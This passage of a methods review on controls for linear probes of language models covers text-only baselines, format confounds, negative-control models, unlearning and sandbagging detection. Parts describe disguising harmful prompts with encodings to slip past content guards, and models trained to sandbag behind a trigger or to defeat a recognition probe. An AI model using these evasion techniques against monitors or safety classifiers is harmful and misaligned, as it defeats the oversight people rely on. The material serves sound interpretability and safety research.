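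Hewitt and Liang's untrained network made memorising easier, whereas random weights in GPT-2 made it harder, possibly because Hewitt and Liang's network still received ELMo's trained word vectors. Selectivity is still a reasonable way to choose between ordinary probes on the same activations, but a difference in selectivity between two models may reflect how each represents words more than it reflects the property under study.

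### Predicting the labels without the activations

Control tasks don't protect against real labels that correlate with a superficial feature of the text. If every harmful prompt were long, a probe that read only length would score well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, so its selectivity would be high. A baseline classifier that doesn't use the activations can expose this. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* makes the comparison by subtracting the strongest baseline's accuracy from the best layer's, in percentage points. Its baselines use word counts and features such as question length and the number of digits, commas and capitalised words.

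The result depends on how strong the baseline is. For information about authorship, *Represented but misread* (2026) compares probes with four:

- sequences of two to four characters;
- single words and pairs of words;
- 14 surface statistics, such as sentence length and punctuation;
- the average of the input embeddings.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that sequences of three to five characters predicted unsafe prompts better than words did. The number of labelled examples also affects how well a text classifier performs. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a word-count classifier for toxic text reached an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. The same probe would appear to add about 0.07 more when compared with the first figure than with the second.

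The observer should also have access to all the text the model has processed by the point where the probe is applied. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies how a model decides whether to intervene, found that probes beat a text classifier modestly before the model wrote out its reasoning and substantially afterwards. The paper concludes that the model represents more about the decision as it reasons, but the classifier was given only the prompt. The reasoning may mention or hint at the decision, so a classifier that was also given the reasoning might have closed much of the gap.

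The network computes its activations from the text, so no text-only baseline can show that the activations contain information the text lacks. A strong enough text classifier, such as another language model, could in principle match any probe. A probe that beats word counts shows that the network has made the property easier to read than word counts do, which is a useful but narrower result.

Researchers can sometimes remove a superficial cue from the data instead of measuring its effect. The probes in *Have I Seen Enough?* predict whether a video clip contains the evidence needed to answer a question. When all the clips without the evidence came from earlier in the video than the evidence, a classifier given only the elapsed time reached an AUROC of 0.950. When those clips came from both before and after the evidence, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.527, while the probe's fell only from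 0.919 to 0.874.

### When the format and the label coincide

Sometimes a superficial cue matches the label perfectly. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested the claim that language models have separate internal states for deductive reasoning (what follows from the premises), inductive reasoning (what pattern the cases suggest) and abductive reasoning (what best explains the observations). They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions of each type and trained linear probes to tell the types apart. At layer 32 of 40, the probes were 100% accurate (permutation test, *p* < 0.0002).

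Each type of question came from a different benchmark, however, so a probe that recognised the benchmark would also be 100% accurate. The abductive questions had two possible answers and the others had four, which gave the probe an obvious cue. The probes still separated deductive from inductive questions almost perfectly when Sahoo and colleagues left out the abductive ones, so the number of answers wasn't the whole explanation. The two remaining benchmarks also differ in vocabulary, style and subject matter.

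Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the parts of the activations they could predict from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response. Probes on what was left scored about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that format explains all of the separation.

The drop to chance cannot support that conclusion. Regressing out the benchmark subtracts roughly each benchmark's average activation vector from the activations for its questions. The three sets of questions then have nearly the same average, so a linear probe, which relies on differences between averages, can barely tell them apart. Accuracy would fall to chance even if Qwen3-14B did have a separate state for each of the three types of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine signal, and they leave a test that removes only the number of options and the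 length for future work.

The study's other evidence is suggestive but weak. The model's written reasoning resembled the expected type in 42.5% of cases, against 33.3% by chance. Pushing the activations from one type towards another improved accuracy no more than random pushes did (*p* = 0.286), but this experiment used at most 15 questions. The study does establish that the original 100% result was no evidence for separate types of reasoning. To find out whether these types exist, researchers would need questions of all three types in the same format and on the same subjects.

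### Controls that cannot fail

The regression on Qwen3-14B would have reduced almost any linear signal to chance. A related mistake is to treat a control's chance-level score as reassuring when no other score was possible. *Have I Seen Enough?* warns that a control like its own last-token probe, whose score is fixed at 0.500, "should never be offered as evidence on its own".

A probe trained on shuffled labels doesn't necessarily score at chance. In one of the paper's datasets, the share of clips with enough evidence ranged from 57% to 90% depending on the source of the footage. The labels were shuffled within groups, which preserved these shares, and the activations also contained information about the source. A probe could therefore partly predict the shuffled labels, and its AUROC was 0.578. The paper rightly compares the real probe's AUROC of 0.827 with 0.578, since comparing it with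 0.5 would overstate the result.

A guaranteed score of 0.5 can be useful when it comes from the design of the data. Another test in the paper paired two clips from one video with two questions, so that each clip contained the evidence for only one question. Every clip then appeared once with each label, so any predictor that used only the video had to score 0.5. The probe scored 0.727, so it must have combined the video with the question.

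The guarantee holds only if both copies of a clip are in the same cross-validation fold. In a different dataset, where the folds separated the copies, a probe on raw image features scored 0.069, as far from chance as 0.931. It had learned a label from one copy and applied it to the other, where it was wrong.

### Compared with a non-capable model

A comparison with a weaker model can miss the problems that these controls detect. In an extreme example, the control task on GPT-2, prompting predicted 74% of the labels correctly on the trained model and 8% on the random one. The labels were drawn at random, so no language model has the ability to predict them, but the difference between the two models would suggest that the trained one does. A trained model that fails a task should differ less from a capable model than a random one does, but it may still represent words or format less clearly.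 A probe that relies on either would then do worse on it for reasons unrelated to the ability. Random labels and text-only classifiers can reveal this reliance without a second model.

But a probe can pass both of these controls on a model that cannot do the task. The smallest model that Villuri and colleagues tested was at chance on logical validity, yet a probe on its activations did much better than a word-overlap baseline. Changing the labels or withholding the activations does not change the model's abilities, so neither control shows whether the signal depends on them. To test that, researchers have to compare cases where the ability is present with cases where it is absent.

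## The case for a model that cannot do the task

In the earlier example, a probe for logical validity scored 0.95 on a trained model and 0.70 on a random-weight network. The gap of 0.25 reflects everything the model learned in training. If the same kind of probe scored 0.90 on a second trained model that cannot judge validity at all, most of the gap would come from things both trained models had learned, and only 0.05 would be left for the ability itself.

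The main argument for using a trained model that fails the task as the null is that it has the general knowledge of language that a random-weight network lacks. It processes the same prompts as the capable model, so any cue in their length or wording can reach its activations too, probably in a similar form. However, researchers can be less sure that it lacks the ability than they can with a random-weight network.

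How closely the control matches the capable model depends on where the control comes from. Researchers have five main sources, and a control from any of them may differ from the capable model in more than the ability. For example, it may use a different tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens.

| Control | What it shares with the capable model | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model of the same family | Usually the tokeniser and much of the training data | Width of the activations, number of layers, every other ability that grows with size |
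| Earlier checkpoint | Architecture, width, tokeniser | Vocabulary, grammar and facts that the model learned later |
| Model trained without the relevant data | Architecture, width, tokeniser, most of the training data | Whatever else the missing data taught; chance variation between training runs |
| Unlearned model | Architecture, width, tokeniser, starting weights | Damage to other abilities |
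| Same model on inputs it cannot handle | Every weight, and the tokeniser | Length, tokens and format of the input |

### Smaller models and earlier checkpoints

A smaller model is the easiest control to get, because developers often release a family of models in several sizes. But a smaller model is usually worse at many things. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested 25 models on the 67 datasets of BLiMP, a benchmark that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. Probes could tell the two apart on 13.4% of the datasets for Pythia-14m and 94.0% for Qwen3-14B, and parameter count was the best predictor of the success rate. A small model that fails at logic may therefore also represent grammar poorly. If a probe for validity relied partly on grammar, it would score lower on the small model, and a researcher could mistake the difference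 for a sign of logical ability. Probes succeeded on at least 27 of the 67 datasets for every model except Pythia-14m, so the smallest model in a family may be a much worse match than the next smallest.

Smaller models also tend to have shorter activation vectors, which puts their probes at a disadvantage. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, measured the effect of width using sentence encoders with no trained weights of their own. They combined pretrained word vectors of 300 numbers each into one vector per sentence, both directly and after multiplying each word vector by a random matrix that expanded it to 4,096 numbers. The expansion raised a classifier's accuracy at sorting questions by type from 81.5% to 88.8%, even though the random matrix contained no information about questions. On film reviews, accuracy hardly changed (77.3% and 77.4%). Wieting and Kiela conclude that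 the proper baseline for an encoder has the same number of dimensions as the encoder. With two language models of different widths, a researcher could project the wider activations down to the narrower size, but this would lose some of the information in them.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses a control that fits the probe to a fixed matrix of random numbers with the same shape as the activations. Those numbers have no connection with the labels, so the probe should score at chance on held-out examples however wide the matrix is. A higher score would point to an error in the pipeline, such as test examples leaking into the training set. The control can't measure how much a wider vector helps when the vector carries information about the input.

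The number of layers matters too, since a search over 40 layers has more chances of a lucky score than a search over 12. If the models come from different families, their tokenisers may split the same word differently, so the last token of a prompt may be a whole word for one model and a fragment for the other. Size also isn't a reliable guide to performance. Villuri and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model did worse than a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family when both answered freely. The larger model had trouble producing an answer in the expected form. When the models chose from fixed answers, accuracy rose with size.

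An earlier checkpoint has the same width, depth and tokeniser as the finished model, but researchers have to decide whether to refit the probe. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) distinguishes a frozen probe, which researchers fit once and reuse unchanged, from one they refit at every checkpoint. Training can change which direction in the activations represents a property. A probe fitted on the finished model may therefore fail on an earlier checkpoint that does represent the property, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the property is absent. Refitting lets the probe find the direction that each checkpoint uses.

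The task in that paper also shows why the best control may be a checkpoint that performs above chance. Each prompt assigns tasks to several entities, adds some distracting text, then asks which task belongs to one of them. Random guessing from the full list of possible tasks succeeds 4% of the time. A model that has learned to name a task from the prompt, but not whose task it is, succeeds one time in *K*, where *K* is the number of tasks in the prompt, or 20% of the time with five tasks. For a claim about matching tasks to entities, a checkpoint at 20% is a better control than one at 4% because it already finds the tasks in the prompt, so what it lacks is closer to the matching ability itself.

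### Models that never learned the task and models made to forget it

Training a second model without the relevant data gives a closer match in principle, because the rest of the training can stay the same. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did this for pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns from a large body of text. It removed text that served as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons, and the resulting models lacked that knowledge and resisted later attempts to restore it. The paper suggests that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. If so, it would be hard to make a control this way for a skill like logical inference, which a model can learn from almost any text.

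Removing the data from a later stage of training takes less compute but may not be enough. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one set of encoders, they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They trained a comparison set on ordinary data cut down to the same size, then probed both sets for tense. They repeated the experiment for whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, and again for its object.

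The probes did almost equally well on encoders trained on ordinary data and on restricted data. In one recurrent encoder, accuracy on tense was 80.4% after ordinary training and 78.4% after training on the past tense alone, where chance is 50%. Across all the encoders and all three properties, probe accuracy on the models trained on restricted data was between 72% and 83%. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense in another encoder dropped from 82.5% to 61.4%. The restricted training removed the need to tell the tenses apart, but it didn't prevent the encoders from doing so. A researcher who fine-tunes a pretrained model on data without the relevant property may likewise find that the model already encodes that property from pretraining.

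Unlearning adjusts a trained model's weights so that it no longer produces certain knowledge. This takes far less compute than retraining, and researchers can compare the model before and after. But developers usually judge unlearning by the model's outputs, and recent work suggests that changing the outputs can leave activations that make the model a poor control.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) uses several methods to make an image classifier forget one of its ten classes, and compares the results with ten reference models trained from scratch without that class. It compares the models' activations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is close to 1 when two networks treat the same images as similar and dissimilar. On images of the missing class, another model trained without it had a CKA of 0.800 with the reference models, while the original classifier, which recognised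 the class 98.7% of the time, had 0.580. The unlearning method SCRUB reduced accuracy on the class to 0%, but CKA also fell, to 0.517, so by this measure the model was further from one that had never seen the class than it had been before unlearning. Another method, UNSIR, also reduced accuracy on the class to 0%, but accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 98% to 28%.

A low CKA doesn't show whether the knowledge is still there, since damage to the activations would lower it too. A model that keeps the knowledge or has damaged activations is a bad control. The figure of 0.800 also shows how much models trained without the relevant data differ from one another by chance, which a researcher can't estimate from a single model.

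For language models there is more direct evidence that the knowledge survives. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, begin with a mathematical point about a model's last step. The model multiplies its final activation vector *R* by a matrix *W* to get one score per token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax ignores any constant added to all the scores. Suppose *v* is a direction for which *Wv* has the same value λ for every token. Moving the activations by an amount *c* along *v* gives

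*W*(*R* + *cv*) = *WR* + *c*λ**1**,

where **1** is a vector of ones, so the output probabilities don't change. The activations can carry any amount of information along *v* without a trace of it appearing in the output.

Reisizadeh and colleagues then looked for such hidden knowledge. They trained a new decoder at each layer of an unlearned model to write out the forgotten answers, and tested it on held-out questions. One question was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer was 2005. After an unlearning method called NPO, the model answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 produced 2005. Another method, RMU, had looked successful under linear probes, but these decoders recovered a good deal of what it was meant to remove.

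Their remedy trains the model against decoders at several layers, so that the decoders can no longer extract the answers. That may be useful for removing dangerous knowledge, but it would create a different problem for a negative control. A probe might score low on such a model because the model was trained to defeat probes, which would make the probe's score on the capable model look better by comparison.

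### The content-guard study

A researcher can also keep the same model and give it inputs it cannot handle. The weights, architecture and tokeniser then stay the same. Zhang and colleagues did this with two content guards, Meta's Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion). When a disguised harmful prompt gets past a guard, either the guard failed to recover the harmful content or it recovered the content and still judged the prompt safe. Further training on verdicts can help only if the guard recovered the content, so it is useful to know which failure occurred.

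Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching topics and disguised each one in 19 ways. Twelve of these encodings were ciphers or codes, such as Base64 and Morse. Two reversed the order of the characters or words. The other five changed the look or spacing of the text, for example by inserting invisible characters or replacing letters with near-identical ones from other alphabets. The researchers named the encoding in a short line before each disguised prompt but didn't ask the guard to decode the prompt.

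They trained 64 linear probes per guard on the plain-text prompts, one for each combination of 32 layers and two token positions. They then scored these probes on the disguised prompts without refitting them, and kept the best of the 64 AUROCs for each encoding. Refitting on the disguised prompts would have let a probe use any difference between the harmful and harmless ones, even if the guard had not decoded anything.

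Picking the best of 64 scores inflates the result, so the permutation test also had to pick the best of 64. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the labels of the disguised prompts 200 times, rescored all 64 probes each time and kept the highest score. An encoding passed if no more than nine of the 200 shuffles scored at least as high as the real labels. They did not shuffle the training labels, because a probe trained on shuffled labels gives nearly the same output for every prompt. Its scores stay very close to 0.5, so almost any real score would look significant by comparison.

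Unrestricted shuffling produced the 17 passes on Llama Guard 3 and 12 on WildGuard mentioned earlier. To see how many of these could be genuine, Zhang and colleagues measured ability without the probes by asking each guard's base model to write out the disguised prompts in plain text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the base of Llama Guard 3, had a success rate of zero on 12 encodings, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the base of WildGuard, had a success rate of zero on 14. The team used these encodings as controls, assuming that a guard cannot decode what its base model cannot.

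Under that assumption, Llama Guard 3 could have decoded at most seven encodings, so at least 10 of its 17 passes were false positives. WildGuard could have decoded at most five, so at least seven of its 12 were.

Three stricter screens followed:

- The length-matched test shuffled labels only among prompts of similar length. Harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and harmless ones 74, so length alone could separate them with an AUROC of 0.654.
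- The control threshold required an encoding to score clearly above the controls.
- The item holdout, which guards against memorising, trained the probes on half the plain-text prompts and scored them on disguised versions of the other half.

Each row below counts the encodings that passed that screen and all those above it.

| Screen | Llama Guard 3: passed | Of these, undecodable by the base model | WildGuard: passed | Of these, undecodable by the base model |
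|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation test | 17 | at least 10 | 12 | at least 7 |
| Length-matched test | 6 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Control threshold | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Item holdout | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

A screen that only rejects encodings may also reject good ones. Most of the encodings the length-matched test removed were undecodable: at least nine of 11 on Llama Guard 3 and at least four of five on WildGuard. Because the test does not use the base model's decoding ability, these figures are independent evidence that it removes the right encodings.

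The zeros in the next row are much weaker evidence, as Zhang and colleagues warn. They count a pass as false if the base model cannot decode the encoding, but they also use those undecodable encodings as the controls for setting the threshold, and they set it so that no control can pass. On WildGuard, the threshold removed only the three remaining undecodable encodings. On Llama Guard 3, it removed one undecodable encoding (a Caesar cipher) and one that the base model could sometimes decode, in which the letters carry extra accent-like marks. The procedure guaranteed all of these removals except the last. A fairer test would set the threshold from some of the undecodable encodings and count how many of the others pass.

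The item holdout splits the prompts without using the base model's ability or the controls, so Zhang and colleagues describe it as free of this problem. But they recalculated the passing threshold from the same controls, and the one encoding the holdout removed, full-width letters on Llama Guard 3, failed because its new score was 0.706 and the threshold was 0.707.

A further check, of the guards' verdicts, ruled out the encoding with accent-like marks for WildGuard. The guard had blocked 25 of 100 harmful prompts disguised this way, but it also blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain-text prompts when they followed the line naming the encoding. Three encodings remained for each guard: look-alike letters, invisible characters and reversed word order. Zhang and colleagues report the ciphers as unmeasured, because a probe that cannot detect whether a guard decoded a prompt gives no evidence that the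 guard failed to decode it.

The study also shows that this kind of control removes more than the harmful content. A Base64 prompt contains no recognisable words, so the guard loses its ordinary language features too. Comparing against such prompts can rule out length and format as explanations, but not the possibility that the guard is responding to a few telling words rather than the meaning of the request. Reversing the word order leaves every word intact, and it passed all the screens on both guards. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the reversal as a check on the method, not a finding. Prompts with words the guard can read but a meaning it cannot recover would be closer to the main case.

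### Running the comparison

The following steps apply the same logic to any source of controls.

1. Measure ability without the probe, on the same prompts the probe will read. The scoring should be generous enough to catch real successes. Zhang and colleagues first required an exact match and found that this counted genuine decodings as failures. It also helps to ask for the answer in more than one form, since a model may fail only at producing the expected format.

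2. Choose the controls by a fixed rule, such as a success rate of zero, before looking at any probe scores. If several candidates qualify, take the ones closest to the capable model in size, training and tokeniser. Use more than one, because the spread between controls shows how large a difference can arise by chance.

3. Run the identical pipeline on the capable case and on every control, with the same number of training examples, the same kind of probe and the same search over layers and positions. If the capable case gets the best of 64 scores, each control must get the best of 64 too. When the control is a different model, refit the probe, because a direction in one model's activations has no fixed meaning in another's. When the control is a different kind of input to the same model, transfer the probe without refitting.

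Researchers should also use a text-only classifier at this step whenever the inputs differ, since the surface cues may differ too. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) computes such a baseline from short sequences of characters. The baseline requires no access to the model, so researchers can add it to any published result whose inputs, labels and data splits are public. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a model saw test questions during training, calls for the strongest classifier researchers can build from surface differences, along with a control on random labels.

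4. Set the control band from the controls' scores, allowing for their spread. Recalculate it after any change to the pipeline, as Zhang and colleagues did when they introduced the item holdout.

5. Compare the capable case with the upper edge of the band. A score above it suggests that the signal depends on something the controls lack, which may be the ability or any of the other differences between them. Record a score inside the band as unmeasured.

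## Does failing the task show that the information is absent?

A model can fail a task even when its activations contain the information the task requires, because that information may not affect its answers. A probe's score depends on the activations, so the probe could still score well on such a model. Most of the controls described so far depend on the assumption that a model that fails the task lacks the information.

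When that happens, the control's high score makes a good probe look bad. Villuri and colleagues' probes for logical validity reached an AUROC of 0.964 on Qwen3-0.6B, the small model that answered YES to every question, and 0.989 on Qwen3-4B, which answered 93% of the questions correctly. A researcher who used the small model as a negative control would attribute only the 0.025 difference to the ability and infer that the probe mostly picks up something else, such as wording. That inference would be wrong if the small model had also computed which conclusions were valid.

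A floored model can hold relevant information for at least four reasons:

- its threshold for answering "yes" is so low that it says yes to everything;
- it doesn't give its answer in the form the scorer expects;
- a prompt or further training has led it to withhold answers it could give;
- it has the intermediate results but doesn't carry out the last step.

### A biased threshold

The logic task has 600 problems, with each of 30 proof structures appearing in 20 subject areas. Villuri and colleagues paired each true conclusion with a false one that differed by a single edit, usually a negation. A language model wrote these false conclusions and might have left patterns that gave them away, so the team produced another 503 by fixed rules. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all of those too. Reversing the order of the options made no difference.

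The probe classified 89.8% of the original 1,200 conclusions correctly. AUROC was at most 0.60 for probes on the first few layers and rose to 0.95 by layer 16. This suggests that the network computes most of the signal rather than carrying it over from the input.

To find out where the information is lost, Villuri and colleagues looked at the model's logits, the scores it gives each token before it produces a word. The YES–NO margin is the difference between two of them:

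*m* = logit(YES) − logit(NO) = *u*·*h*,

where *h* is the final activation vector and *u* is the difference between the output weights for the two words. A model that may only choose between the two words answers YES whenever *m* is above zero.

On Qwen3-0.6B, the margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, without any probe. But every margin was positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. If a valid conclusion had a margin of 3.4 and an invalid one 2.5, the model would rank them correctly but answer YES to both. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single new threshold of about 2.93, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, again on held-out proof structures. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and required no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid.

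Worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. With four examples, the average margin moved very close to zero and accuracy rose to 82%, while the margin's AUROC hardly changed (0.880 to 0.893). The examples evidently moved the threshold more than they taught the model any logic. When the model could write out its reasoning first, accuracy reached 90%, but that result is weaker evidence of what the activations held beforehand, because the written steps may add new computation.

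Part of the probe's success does not depend on logical inference. With the premises removed from the input, a probe still scored 0.817, against 0.962 with them, so it could often identify an invalid conclusion by its implausibility alone. Negations were especially easy to identify this way (0.933). When the false conclusion was a grammatical sentence that only swapped who did what, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The small model therefore holds some information about what follows from the premises, but 0.964 overstates how much. Plausibility may also account for part of the 81%.

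A model that scores at chance with one wording of the prompt may look competent with another. Villuri and colleagues tried 120 combinations of model, phrasing, answer labels and option order. In the 90 that used meaningful labels, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). When the average was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was at chance regardless of how well the margin ranked the conclusions.

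### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes in which a model's answers carry no information about the correct answers. Comparing the margin with a probe shows which regime applies.

| Regime | YES–NO margin | Probe | What could restore correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Ranks answers well | Ranks answers well | Moving the threshold |
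| Concealment | Near chance | Ranks answers well | Access to the activations |
| Absence | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing |

"Concealment" here means that the model's layers compute the verdict but its output weights pick up a different direction in the activations. It doesn't imply intent. Qwen3-0.6B mainly shows miscalibration, since the probe adds only 0.076 to the margin's AUROC. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe adds 0.008. "Absence" means only that linear probes find nothing beyond what the margin shows, as happened on a maze task with paths too long for the small model to follow.

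The scheme leaves out a case that the same study found. When Qwen3-4B was prompted to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the margin's AUROC fell to 0.03 for one order of the options, which means the model ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. Changing the threshold can't correct a reversed ranking, and a researcher who checked only for a high AUROC would wrongly conclude that the information was missing.

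The scheme is also circular when used to choose a negative control. The only way to tell concealment from absence in the table is to run a probe, but the control is meant to test that probe. If researchers reject every candidate on which the probe scores well, it will score low on the remaining controls because of how they were chosen, and the probe will look better than it is. The margin avoids this problem because it uses only the model's own output weights, so researchers can safely use it to reject candidates. To rule out concealment, they need evidence that doesn't come from the probe they are testing.

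### Answers in the wrong form

A scorer can also mark a model wrong when the model has the answer but doesn't put it in the expected form. This is why the 8-billion-parameter model that Villuri and colleagues tested did worse on free-form answers than a smaller model from the same family. Of its 1,200 responses, 113 contained neither YES nor NO, and the scorer counted all of them as errors. Its accuracy was 84.8% on free-form answers and 94.3% when it had to choose between the two words.

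An unlearned model can similarly fail a task while retaining the information it seems to have lost. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studies models trained to forget facts about fictitious authors. A typical question gives an author's birthplace and date of birth and asks for the full name. The experiment supplied the start of the answer, which restated the question and ended in "is", so the model only had to add the name. Models that had largely stopped producing such sentences then gave the correct name about 90% of the time. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the usual form of the answer and left the name intact.

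### Withheld answers

A model is sandbagging when it does worse on a test than it could. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts the Concealed Information Test, a technique from criminal investigation, to tell sandbagging from ignorance. In the original test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and measures whether the suspect reacts more strongly to the true one.

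For a language model, the details are the options of a multiple-choice question. For question *q* and option *j*, let *x*(*q*,*j*) be the activation vector at the option's last token, let *c* be the correct option, and let *k* be the number of options. Dingeto computes a recognition direction from a set *K* of questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal anything:

*w* = average over *q* in *K* of [ *x*(*q*,*c*) − (1/(*k* − 1)) Σ *x*(*q*,*j*) ],

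where the sum runs over the wrong options. So *w* is the average difference between a right option and the wrong ones beside it. On a new question, each option gets the score *r*(*j*) = *x*(*q*,*j*)·*w*, and the option with the highest score counts as the one the model recognises. If four options score 0.3, 2.1, 0.4 and −0.2, the recognised answer is the second, whatever the model writes.

When eight models were prompted to give answers they knew were wrong, the probe picked the right option 70–87% of the time, depending on the model. On questions the models could not answer correctly even when answering honestly, it did so 28–40% of the time, somewhat above the 25% expected from guessing. The probe reached 85% on a model that Dingeto had trained to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger, and 93% on another research group's model that needed a password to show its ability. Any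 of these models could look incapable in an ordinary test.

A probe could get such results by detecting the answer the model is about to give and ruling it out. With two options, this always leaves the right answer when the model lies. Dingeto therefore used more than two options, fitted the direction on honest answers and tested it on dishonest ones. A two-option probe that had scored 0.985 fell to chance under this test, while the recognition probe still worked.

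Unlearning gave different results. On a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, the unlearning method RMU lowered recognition in Gemma-2-9B from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never been able to answer. In a separate version of Qwen2.5-7B, recognition of biology answers fell from 85% to 36% after RMU and 38% after NPO, against 35% for unknown questions. In zephyr-7b-beta, recognition fell only part of the way, to 46% and 51%.

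The evidence is mixed for Dingeto's claim that the loss is specific to the subject the model was trained to forget. In a run that targeted only cybersecurity, recognition of that subject fell to 34%, but recognition of biology also fell from 91% to 68%, and of chemistry from 76% to 51%. Biology and chemistry both remained readable, but a model with that much damage outside the target would be a poor match for the original.

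Dingeto acknowledges that the probe cannot distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had. That ambiguity is harmless in a negative control, which only needs to lack the information. The more important problem is that a low score can occur when the information is still there. Dingeto trained one model to answer wrongly without a trigger and also to defeat the recognition probe. The model answered correctly 71% of the time with the trigger and 11% without it. Guessing would give 25%, so the model must still have had information about which answer was right. Yet without the trigger, recognition was 34%, about the level for unknown questions, and a non-linear probe did no better.

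### Does unlearning erase or suppress?

Dingeto counts knowledge as erased when no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, but doesn't rule out restoring it through further training. Under this definition, the result depends on how thoroughly researchers search for a way to recover the knowledge. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, adding the first words of the answer to the prompt brought back most of the forgotten names. Researchers who asked only the original question could have classed those names as erased.

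Several other studies conclude that unlearning mostly suppresses knowledge:

- *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) tested four methods, including RMU and NPO. All of them changed what the model wrote but left in place the internal signature by which a probe could detect memorised text.
- *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) recovered a substantial share of the forgotten answers without giving the models any new knowledge. Questions that required several steps were often easier to recover than direct ones.
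- *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered over half of the lost performance on English questions by adding a vector to the activations while the model ran. The vector came from a second model that had unlearned facts about other authors, so it is unlikely to have contained the missing answers itself.

The most direct challenge to a multiple-choice test comes from Reisizadeh and colleagues, who trained decoders to write out forgotten answers from a model's activations. They point out that a model can fail every multiple-choice question while such a decoder still extracts the answers. They found leakage on all three unlearning benchmarks they used, one of which covers the same hazardous subjects that Dingeto tested.

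Both sets of results can be right. Dingeto found that one direction no longer separated right options from wrong ones. A trained decoder has a weight for every combination of activation and vocabulary token, so it can find information along many more directions. The safest reading is that RMU removes the signal a simple recognition probe depends on but may leave other traces of the same facts. An unlearned model could then be a usable control for a linear probe on multiple-choice options but a bad one for a decoder that writes out answers.

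*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows how this kind of suppression can work in a very small network. The network's output passes through a ReLU, a function that turns every negative number into zero. After the network was trained to suppress one feature, its score for that feature was still informative but was negative, so the ReLU turned it into zero. Restoring the bias added before the ReLU, a single number, to its value from an earlier checkpoint made some of that information visible in the output again. This resembles the fixed threshold in Qwen3-0.6B, but the paper does not claim that unlearning in large language models works the same way.

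### The parts without the sum

A model sometimes fails because it never does the last step. The final answer may then be absent even though everything needed to compute it is present. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon (74 + 6 = 80). The models had to answer at once, without written reasoning. Both got more sums right when the prompt placed a row of dots, which are meaningless filler tokens, between the question and the answer.

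Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the models computed over the dots. The logit lens applies a model's final output step to activations from earlier layers and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Unlike a probe, it needs no training. For prompts with ten dots, they checked how often the relevant numbers were the two highest-ranked number tokens.

| | DeepSeek V3, right answers | DeepSeek V3, wrong answers | Kimi K2, right answers | Kimi K2, wrong answers |
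|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both atomic numbers in the top two | 34.0% | 55.4% | 72.4% | 81.8% |
| Their sum in the top two | 21.7% | 2.0% | 11.2% | 0.7% |

When the models were wrong, they had usually retrieved the facts and failed to add them. The atomic numbers appeared more often when the answer was wrong, because the sum no longer took one of the top places. This pattern doesn't hold for questions about the last letter of a capital city's name. The city was among the top two in 58% of DeepSeek V3's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones, so in some cases the model had failed to retrieve the city.

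These are the errors of models that often succeed, but a model that never added correctly could fail in the same way. Whether it would make a good control depends on what the probe is meant to detect. For a probe that looks for the atomic number of tungsten, it would be useless, because it has that number. For a claim that a model adds, it would be an excellent control, even though a probe might score well on it. Suppose one set of weights *a* gives the first number, *a*·*h* = *A*₁, and another gives the second, *b*·*h* = *A*₂. Then

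(*a* + *b*)·*h* = *A*₁ + *A*₂,

so a linear probe can produce the sum from a network that never computed it. A high score on the control would correctly warn the researcher that the probe may be doing the addition.

### Judging ability from a related model

All the tests so far require a model that can attempt the task. Zhang and colleagues could not test their content guards this way, so they judged each guard by its base model's responses. A response counted as a success if it contained the original text or matched its characters and main words closely enough.

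Safety training could have given a guard an ability that its base model lacks. Zhang and colleagues argue that this error would be conservative. If the guard could decode one of the control encodings, the probe would score higher on it and the control threshold would rise, which can only remove findings.

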